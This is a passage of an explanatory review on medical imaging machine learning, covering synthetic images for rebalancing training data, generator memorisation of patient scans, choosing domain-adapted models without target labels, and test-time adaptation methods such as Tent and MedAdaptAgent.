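Dermatologists judged only half of 488 generated photographs good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis for those photographs was right 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% in a separate test on real photographs.

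### What rebalancing removes

Suppose a training set has 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals, A and B. Of the 200 ill patients, 180 come from A and 20 from B. The last column gives the AUROC of a classifier that predicts illness from the hospital alone.

| Training set | Ill at A | Ill at B | Healthy at A | Healthy at B | Ill patients from A | AUROC from hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
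| Real images | 180 | 20 | 820 | 980 | 90% | 0.72 |
| Plus 2,000 generated by Ktena's rule | 280 | 120 | 1,720 | 1,880 | 70% | 0.61 |
| Plus 320 generated only to fill the gaps | 180 | 180 | 980 | 980 | 50% | 0.50 |

Ktena's rule adds 100 ill and 900 healthy synthetic patients to each hospital's data. This weakens the link between hospital and illness but does not remove it, because the real images are still unbalanced. Training on generated images alone would remove the link.

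Adding 160 ill patients at B and 160 healthy ones at A also removes the link, but it creates a new one between illness and generated images. Half of the generated images show illness, compared with a tenth of the real ones. If the generator leaves any visible trace, the classifier can use it to predict illness. Ktena's rule avoids this by keeping illness equally common overall in real and generated images.

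Neither approach removes a cue that the generator's code leaves out. Suppose both hospitals use portable X-ray machines for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and nobody recorded which machine was used. A generator that learns the data well will reproduce those proportions, so portable X-rays will remain eight times as common among ill patients in every row of the table. To balance machine type between ill and healthy patients, a team would have to record it and add it to the code.

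Generated images also inherit the source's labelling rule, so adding more of them does not correct concept shift.

Filling the gap at B is also hard because the generator's training data includes only 20 ill patients from B. The generator has to combine B's image style, learned mostly from healthy patients, with signs of disease learned mostly at A. If it only copies the images of those 20 patients, the result is little different from repeating them.

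### Patients and scanners the generator has not seen

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built a chest X-ray generator, RoentGen-v2, in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on about 67,000 X-rays from one Boston hospital, each with its report and the patient's age, sex and race. They then requested equal numbers of images for four racial groups and discarded the images that failed an automatic check.

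Only 2,452 of the real training images showed Asian patients. About 37% of the requests for synthetic images of Asian patients failed, compared with less than 0.2% for each of the other groups. Some of these failures may be errors by the checking software, which also misidentified race in some real X-rays.

An unseen scanner is a harder case because the generator has no examples from it. Ktena's slide generator had codes for three hospitals but not for hospital 5. The classifier still improved at hospital 5, but the best version also used random colour changes, which can produce stains that none of the three hospitals used. A generator could learn a new scanner's general look from unlabelled images, but it would still have to infer how each disease appears on that scanner.

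### Generated X-rays at outside hospitals

Moroianu and colleagues ran a broader test on outside hospitals, using 565,154 X-rays generated by RoentGen-v2. They compared training on a mix of generated and real images with training on the generated images first and then fine-tuning on the real ones. The table gives average AUROC across findings. MIMIC-CXR is the Boston collection, and the other four datasets come from elsewhere.

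| Training | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
| Real and generated mixed | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Generated first, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

Mixing helped at three of the four outside hospitals but not on familiar patients, which fits Ktena's finding that X-ray gains were larger on new patients. Training in two stages helped everywhere and narrowed the gap in missed illness between patient groups by an average of 19.3%. But on PadChest, the AUROC gap between groups defined by sex and age grew from 0.295 to 0.315.

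Some of the gain may come from Stable Diffusion's pretraining on a vast number of web images. The study did not compare its method with self-supervised pretraining on the same real X-rays, which would be a simpler way to get more from them.

The team also reports that two-stage training with fewer than 10,000 real images matched ordinary training on all 66,000. But the generator had already learned from the full collection and its reports, so the result does not show that a hospital with only 10,000 labelled images could build an equally good one. Such a hospital could still benefit by downloading the finished generator.

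### Generated images against real ones

Generated images are cheap to produce, and many studies add far more of them than there are real ones. In Moroianu and colleagues' tests at outside hospitals, classifiers trained only on generated X-rays needed at least 300,000 to match those trained on 66,000 real ones, or between four and five generated images for each real one. Torralba and Efros had estimated a similar ratio for replacing photographs from one collection with photographs from another. On patients from the same source as the training data, classifiers trained on even 565,000 generated images scored slightly below those trained on the real ones, at 0.756 against 0.772. Khosravi and colleagues, whose work Moroianu and colleagues summarise, needed only twice as many generated X-rays to match real ones.

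Replacing real images one for one with generated ones is a stricter test. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) ran this test on embryo images. When generated images replaced more than 60% of the real ones, accuracy fell significantly for every model tested.

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that a classifier of trauma images scored 75.41 with images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model and 77.48 with real images alone. The generated images were easier to separate into classes than real ones, so they may have done little to improve the classifier on difficult cases. Ktena's team had suggested that typical-looking images make a classifier more robust. Both could be true if typical images help with rare diseases but add little when the classifier already recognises the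 obvious cases.

Generated images can help more when the dataset is small. For bowel polyps, *Diverse Image Generation with Diffusion Models and Cross Class Label Learning* (2025) used 16 real images per video and added an equal number of generated ones, which raised balanced accuracy by 1.14% to 4.75%. The gains were smaller with more real images.

The benefit can also depend on the classifier. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, added 8,012 generated images to an equal number of real ones and trained two networks to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion. They scored the networks with F2, which gives missed cases more weight than false alarms.

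| Training data | Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.515 | 0.558 |
| Plus randomly chosen generated images | 0.556 | 0.547 |
| Plus images chosen by a standard quality score | 0.570 | 0.558 |
| Plus images chosen by the team's method | 0.584 | 0.552 |

Generated images helped Swin-B, which had the lower score without them, but not ResNet-50. The scores with generated images are averages over 30 selections, while each real-only score comes from a single run. Increasing the number of generated images to 20,000 made no significant difference. The test images came from the same archive as the training images, so the experiment does not show how either network would perform on images from an outside clinic.

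Synthetic images need to be medically accurate as well as plentiful. Kumarasinghe and colleagues describe work by Wang's group in which generated images of skin disease were often medically wrong and made diagnosis worse. After the group used expert feedback to correct the generator, diagnostic accuracy rose by 9 to 14 percentage points.

### Copies of training patients

A generator may also reproduce its training images, which exposes patients' data and adds no variety. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained generators on CT, MRI and X-ray collections and produced as many images as each training set contained. They measured how similar each training image was to its closest match among other real images, and counted a generated image as a copy if its similarity to a training image exceeded the 95th percentile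 of those values.

On average, 68.7% of the generated images were copies, and they reproduced 37.2% of the training images. For a set of 10,000 X-rays, the figures were 54.5% and 32.6%. The threshold for counting an image as a copy is somewhat arbitrary, but it mostly agreed with a person's judgement. In a check on X-rays, it correctly flagged 83.3% of the copies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the new images. These generators did not take a diagnosis as input, so the rates may differ for conditional models such as Ktena's.

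Replication rates also vary widely between kinds of scan. In *RELICT-NI*, human raters classified 90% of generated head CT scans as replicas, but only 10% of generated scans of the brain's blood vessels.

Dar and colleagues found less copying with larger training sets, smaller networks and random image alterations. But preventing copies can make a generator worse at filling gaps. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that smaller models copied less but failed to reproduce rare features. A feature had to appear in a minimum number of training images before the generator could use it in new ones. With fewer, the generator copied the images or left the feature out. The 20 ill patients at hospital B could fall below such a minimum.

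Copying was much rarer in the skin-lesion study. Kumarasinghe and colleagues generated 275,472 images, and only 7 reached a similarity of 0.97 to a training image, although their check may miss copies that look somewhat different. The generator setting with the best standard quality score also produced the images closest to the training data, but on average even these were no closer than photographs of real lesions not used in training.

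## Choosing an adapted model without target labels: 80,000 models tested in 2026

Adapting a model to a new hospital usually produces hundreds of candidates. Every method has settings, such as how strongly to align the features, and researchers save copies of the network at many points in training. Without target labels, researchers cannot measure which candidate works best at the new hospital. Many earlier studies avoided this problem by using target labels to choose, which is called oracle selection. The tumour-slide tests used labels from an extra hospital to choose.

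A validator is a score that ranks candidate models without target labels. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim tested several in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021). When they used target labels to choose the models, known as oracle selection, adaptation algorithms differed less in accuracy than earlier papers had suggested. Choosing with a validator instead reduced accuracy by more than the difference between algorithms, so a gain published under oracle selection might not appear in practice.

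### Four validators

The simplest validator is source accuracy, the share of held-out source images that a model classifies correctly. It uses no target data. On the tumour slides, it would have ranked Pseudo-Label above the source-only model, although Pseudo-Label did much worse at hospital 5.

Importance-weighted validation also uses source labels, but gives more weight to source images that resemble the target:

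(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where w(x) is the importance weight. With correct weights and pure covariate shift, this average estimates the loss on the target. Like weighted training, it becomes unreliable when the two sets of images barely overlap.

Entropy needs only the model's predictions on target images. For one image with predicted class probabilities p, it is

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

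An even guess between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a fully confident prediction has an entropy of 0. The validator averages entropy over the target images and selects the model with the lowest average, on the assumption that confident models are usually right.

Information maximisation, or InfoMax, also rewards confidence, but requires the model to use all the classes:

H(average of p over all images) − average of H(p).

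The first term is large when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, half of them ill, and three candidate models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ill patients a model classifies correctly and the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Average entropy | InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident, right for 86 patients, calls half of them ill | 86% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
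| 99% confident that everyone is healthy | 50% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 99% confident, calls a random half of them ill | 50% | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Both useless models score better on entropy than the good one because their predictions are more confident. InfoMax gives the lowest score to the model that labels everyone healthy, but it ranks the random model first.

InfoMax can also favour the worse model when one class is rare. If 16% of patients are ill, a model that classifies every patient correctly with complete certainty scores 0.44. A model that detects all the ill patients but falsely flags 40% of the healthy ones labels about half of all patients as ill, and scores higher, at 0.69.

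### Ten algorithms and thirteen validators

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested the whole procedure on medical images, from adapting models to choosing one. The models had to recognise Alzheimer's disease in four collections of brain scans, pneumonia in four of chest X-rays and glaucoma in one of retinal images. The researchers adapted models between collections in eleven ways.

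The researchers compared ten adaptation algorithms, including DANN, and 13 validators. They ran each algorithm at three strengths and saved 50 copies of the network during each run. For any one transfer between brain scans or X-rays, nine of the algorithms were suitable, which gave 1,350 adapted candidates per transfer. Including repetitions, they trained over 80,000 models.

The table gives balanced accuracy for the transfer from ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, two phases of an American study of Alzheimer's disease, and the average over all eleven transfers. The "adapted" columns show results when the validator chooses among all the algorithms. DEV-N is a variant of importance-weighted validation. The averages for single validators, and all the source-only averages, are calculated from the study's results for each transfer.

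| Model chosen by | ADNI-1 → ADNI-2, source-only | ADNI-1 → ADNI-2, adapted | Eleven transfers, source-only | Eleven transfers, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 81.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Importance-weighted validation | 76.8% | 76.7% | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Entropy | 60.9% | 50.0% | 64.8% | 54.1% |
| InfoMax | 84.2% | 83.2% | 74.2% | 71.5% |
| DEV-N | 80.9% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
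| Best validator for each transfer | 85.2% | 85.7% | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| Oracle | 88.2% | 93.2% | 79.9% | 84.5% |

(The study's version of source accuracy uses the loss on source images instead of the share classified correctly.)

When models were chosen using target labels (oracle selection), adaptation raised the average from 79.9% to 84.5%, not far below the 87.5% of target-trained models. With the best validator for each transfer, the adapted average was 78.2%. Even that figure overstates what a real hospital could expect, because finding the best validator also requires target labels.

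A hospital that used one validator throughout would have gained almost nothing from adaptation. DEV-N had the highest adapted average of the 13 validators, and its gain over source-only models was 0.8 points. With each of the four validators explained above, adapted models were less accurate on average than source-only models chosen by the same validator. The source-only candidates come from one training method instead of eight or nine, so there are fewer ways to choose a bad model.

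### One transfer in detail

For ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, adaptation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when DEV-N is used to choose both models, from 80.9% for the source-only model to 85.7% for the adapted one. The usual comparison makes this look like negative transfer because it uses a source-only accuracy of 88.2%, which comes from oracle selection.

With eight of the 13 validators, however, the adapted model was the less accurate of the two. Entropy did worst. In all five repetitions it chose a model with a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, the score of a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis.

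Part of the gap between DEV-N and the oracle is probably luck. ADNI-2 contains 391 people, so each of the five repetitions tested the models on about 78, and the oracle chose the model that did best on those same people. On 78 people, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 88% of the time varies by about four points. The best of 1,350 such measurements will usually be higher than that model's accuracy on new patients.

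Luck cannot fully explain these gaps. The largest, 10.6 points, occurred when models were adapted from the RSNA X-ray collection to a collection of 5,856 children's X-rays. Xiong and colleagues repeated that transfer with three other network designs and still found gaps of 6.1 to 8.3 points.

### Why the scores fail

A validator works if it ranks the candidates in roughly the order of their accuracy on the target. Xiong and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

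Validators often worked when comparing candidates from a single algorithm. On ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, source accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among candidates from one algorithm. When the researchers pooled the ten best-scoring candidates from each algorithm and ranked them together, the correlation fell to −0.04. Some fall is expected because candidates with similar scores are harder to rank, but these are the candidates a hospital has to choose among.

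A validator can also work for one algorithm and mislead for another. On one of the retinal transfers, a validator called BNM had a correlation of 0.88 for the candidates of one adversarial algorithm and −0.42 for those of a pseudo-label algorithm.

Fixing the algorithm in advance would avoid comparisons between algorithms, but the best algorithm also varies from one transfer to another. CoUDA, designed for medical images, was the best choice for the children's X-rays. When the choice was limited to CoUDA models, ten of the 13 validators gave a model more accurate than 79.1%, the best result any validator achieved across all algorithms. On another X-ray transfer, from the CRD collection to the LDD collection, even the best CoUDA model reached only 63.6%, compared with 76.0% for the best source-only model.

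### A low ceiling between two retinal images

Better model selection would help little with the retinal images. The collection contains two kinds of image of the same 10,000 eyes: OCT scans and scanning laser ophthalmoscopy (SLO) images, which are flat pictures of the back of the eye. The mix of patients and the share with glaucoma are therefore the same for both kinds.

| Source → target | Source-only (oracle) | Best validator | Adapted (oracle) | Target-trained |
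|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLO → OCT | 60.7% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 74.4% |
| OCT → SLO | 61.9% | 62.7% | 67.4% | 75.0% |

Even the best candidate closed only 36% of the gap when adapting from SLO to OCT, and 42% when adapting from OCT to SLO. None of the candidates was good enough for diagnosis, so these transfers need better adaptation before model selection matters much.

Some of the selected models were worse than guessing, such as the one InfoMax chose for adaptation from SLO to OCT, which had an accuracy of 45.3%. Alignment may have matched some healthy eyes in one kind of image with diseased eyes in the other, much as it can match one digit with another. Such a model can still be very confident and split the patients about evenly between healthy and diseased, and InfoMax measures only those two properties.

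### Averaging many models or labelling a few images

Xiong and colleagues tried two ways to avoid choosing a validator. In the first, an ensemble, they used each of the 13 validators to select one model from each of the nine algorithms, then averaged the predictions of the selected models, up to 117 in all.

The second was to label a few target images and pick the candidate that classified the most of them correctly. The labelled sample was between 5 and 25 people for brain scans, and between 1% and 5% of the images for other data.

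| Choice of model | ADNI-1 → ADNI-2 | RSNA → children | CRD → LDD | Mean of eleven transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best validator, in hindsight | 85.7% | 79.1% | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| Ensemble | 89.0% | 80.0% | 55.1% | 78.0% |
| 5 scans or 1% labelled | 78.6% | 76.5% | 77.1% | 74.8% |
| 25 scans or 5% labelled | 87.5% | 85.0% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Oracle | 93.2% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The ensemble, which a hospital could use without hindsight, nearly matched the best validator on average and was more accurate on eight of the eleven transfers.

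The ensemble failed on the transfer from CRD to LDD, with an accuracy of 55.1%. About two thirds of the 117 chosen models had accuracies of 60% or less on this transfer, and averaging cancels mistakes only if the models make different ones. A hospital without labels could not have noticed the failure, but labelling 1% of the images was enough to find a model with 77.1% accuracy.

Five labelled brain scans are too few to choose reliably among 1,350 models. A model that is 80% accurate has about a one-in-three chance of classifying all five correctly, and a 90% accurate model has a 59% chance, so hundreds would tie for first place. With 25 scans, the chances of a perfect score fall to 0.4% and 7%, which makes the better models easier to identify. The brain-scan results may also be slightly too good, because the labelled people came from the same small group that the researchers used to measure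 accuracy.

Even the smallest labelling budget did about as well as using DEV-N throughout, at 74.8% against 74.2%. But labelling even a small percentage of images can take a lot of work. One per cent of the RSNA collection is more than 260 X-rays, and an expert needs a long time to assess a single brain scan. Xiong and colleagues suggest that fewer labels might be enough if the images are chosen selectively, for example by picking those on which the candidate models disagree.

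### Choosing the model that agrees with the others

Running over a hundred models for every patient is expensive. The same group also proposed a method that uses the ensemble only to choose a single model. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, do this in four steps:

1. Let each validator nominate one model from each algorithm.
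2. For each target image, average the class probabilities of the nominated models, and take the most likely class as a reference label.
3. For each class, calculate how many of the images with that reference label a candidate puts in the same class. Average these shares over the classes.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose the reference labels 40 patients ill and 60 healthy, and a candidate agrees on 36 of the ill and 48 of the healthy. Its score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A model that confidently labels everyone healthy ranks first by entropy, but here it scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and ranks below the candidate.

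On seven transfers between brain scans or X-rays, the chosen models averaged 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for DEV-N, the best single validator, and 90.8% for the oracle. The gap to the oracle fell from 9.3 to 6.4 points.

About half of this gain did not depend on validators. When the researchers built the reference from every candidate instead of only the nominated ones, the chosen models averaged 83.0%. Most candidates were evidently good enough for the majority to be a useful guide.

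The method would probably have failed on CRD to LDD, which was not one of the seven transfers. The reference labels come from the same kind of average as the ensemble, which was right only 55.1% of the time on that transfer, so a candidate that agreed closely with them would be nearly as inaccurate.

The method also requires a hospital to train many models but use only one. A run on brain scans took between 6 and 15 hours on one graphics processor, so training nine algorithms at three strengths each would take roughly 160 to 400 hours.

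### Minimising entropy during use

Entropy has a second role in test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model on unlabelled target data as they arrive. The method Tent, from 2021, uses entropy as its training loss. It changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each feature and then apply a learned scale and shift. For each new batch of images, it works like this:

1. Predict the class probabilities for the batch.
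2. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions.
3. Adjust the scales and shifts slightly to lower that entropy.
4. Continue with the next batch.

Hospitals don't have to share their training data for this, and it needs no separate training stage. But lowering entropy makes a model more confident in whatever it already predicts, even when the prediction is wrong. If a tumour patch has a 60% predicted chance of being normal, its entropy is 0.67. Raising that chance to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33, so the update strengthens the mistake.

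Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) tracked this on the Camelyon tumour slides in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. They trained a network on slides from hospital 2 and adapted it to two other hospitals by minimising entropy. The table shows the share of patches that are normal and the share that the network classified as normal.

| Target | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
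|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At hospital 4, the network had a mild bias towards "normal", and adaptation reduced it. At hospital 5, the network wrongly classified at least 35% of all patches as normal before adaptation, and afterwards it no longer found any tumours.

Nielen and colleagues explain that a change of hospital can push the features of many tumour patches across the decision boundary, onto the side for normal tissue. The boundary stays fixed during adaptation, so minimising entropy moves the patches on the normal side further from it, whatever their true class. Because the scales and shifts apply to every patch, this also moves the few patches that the network still recognised as tumour towards the normal side. The network can end up predicting a single class for every patch, a failure called model collapse.

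Their remedy divides each patch's entropy by

K × (share of patches with the same predicted class),

where K is the number of classes. When the network calls 85% of patches normal and 15% tumour, each "normal" patch gets a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" patch 3.33. Both groups then have the same total influence on the update.

Across all pairs of Camelyon hospitals, the original network had a mean balanced accuracy of 87.4%. Tent raised this to 87.9% and the reweighted version to 96.5%. Despite its small average gain, Tent fell to about 50% on many pairs, whereas the reweighted version never collapsed.

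The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On mammograms, reweighting raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.7%. On brain tumours, it raised one network's accuracy from 42.9% to 44.0%, slightly less than Tent did, and lowered another's from 37.2% to 36.5%.

Camelyon also suits the remedy unusually well, because half of its labelled patches contain tumour. On an ordinary slide only about 5% do, so a network that classified 95% of patches as normal could be right, but reweighting would still give the rare class as much influence as the common one. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that uneven class proportions can make their method less reliable.

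### Medical benchmarks for test-time adaptation

Other methods adapt the image, the features or the expected shape of an organ instead of minimising entropy. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared 20 methods for outlining organs and lesions in seven kinds of medical image, from MRI to skin photographs. No family of methods was always best. Methods that changed the image's appearance were more stable when the shift was mild, and several methods lost a lot of accuracy when the hospital or device differed greatly.

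The benchmark uses one pair of datasets for each kind of image. For CT, the source is 131 liver scans from several institutions and the target is 20 scans from a French institution. A method that does well on this pair might not work well on CT scans in general.

*MedAdaptAgent* (October 2026) shows how often such updates make a model worse. Gu, Liu and colleagues adapted segmentation networks to ten new settings without labels. They tried Tent, two later methods meant to make it more stable (SAR and EATA), and BN reset, which only recalculates the averages in the normalisation layers.

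| Method, without target labels | Mean Dice score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | – |
| BN reset | 0.439 | 6 of 10 |
| Tent | 0.457 | 6 of 10 |
| SAR | 0.278 | 7 of 10 |
| EATA | 0.277 | 7 of 10 |
| MedAdaptAgent | 0.502 | 0 of 10 |

Each method can still help in some settings. Tent raised the Dice score on one set of eye photographs from 0.383 to 0.707 but lowered it on brain tumours from 0.449 to 0.131. Choosing the version with the lowest entropy did not distinguish such cases. It replaced the original model in nine of the ten settings and made results worse in five of those.

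### Comparing every update with the original model

MedAdaptAgent uses a language model to examine the network and the new hospital's data and choose which adaptation methods to try. It then uses fixed rules, rather than the language model, to decide whether to accept each adapted model. These rules compare the adapted model with the original and keep the original unless there is enough evidence of an improvement.

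Without labels, that evidence consists of the predictions' confidence and plausibility, and a language model's visual comparison of the old and new outlines. When Gu and colleagues used any one of these signals alone, they accepted harmful updates. When they required the signals to agree, two updates remained, both beneficial.

Because of this caution, the system kept the original model on abdominal scans, where BN reset would have raised the Dice score from 0.089 to 0.385. Choosing the best available version in all ten settings would have raised the mean from 0.483 to 0.558. The system raised it to 0.502, about a quarter of the possible gain.

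When labels are available, the rules compare both models on the same labelled images and estimate how much the difference varies from case to case. Gu and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with 12 labelled images, or 18 where there were nine classes. They made 52 choices, with four random draws of images for each of 13 transfers.

| Rule for replacing the original | Mean AUROC | Choices that made the model worse | Largest loss |
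|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the labelled images | 0.827 | 13 of 52 | 0.343 |
| Comparison with the original | 0.839 | 9 of 52 | 0.184 |

Both rules had the same candidates and labels, so the differences come from the comparison. The drop from 13 harmful choices to nine could be partly chance, because the 52 choices involve only 13 transfers. Even after the drop, about one choice in six made the model worse.

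Labelled images improved results much more when used to train a model than when used only to choose one. With 20 labelled images in each of the ten segmentation settings, the mean Dice score was 0.774 when the system could fine-tune the network on them, and none of the ten models got worse. When the system could use the same images only to choose among models adapted without labels, the mean was 0.527. This agrees with the results for fine-tuning on local labels in other settings. The scores may be somewhat high, since slices from the same patient could appear in both the labelled images and the test set.

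The rules also reject some good models. A public network for outlining the spleen improved substantially on new CT scans after adaptation, but its gain on the two scans reserved for choosing a model was only 0.028, below the required margin, so the system kept the original network, which had a Dice score of 0.386.

An adapted model can beat the original and still perform poorly if the original was very poor. In a test on prostate images, Tent raised AUROC from 0.479 to 0.508, which was the best result of any method tried but still about as good as guessing. A hospital can therefore set a minimum score, and if no model reaches it, MedAdaptAgent delivers no model, only a report of what it tried.
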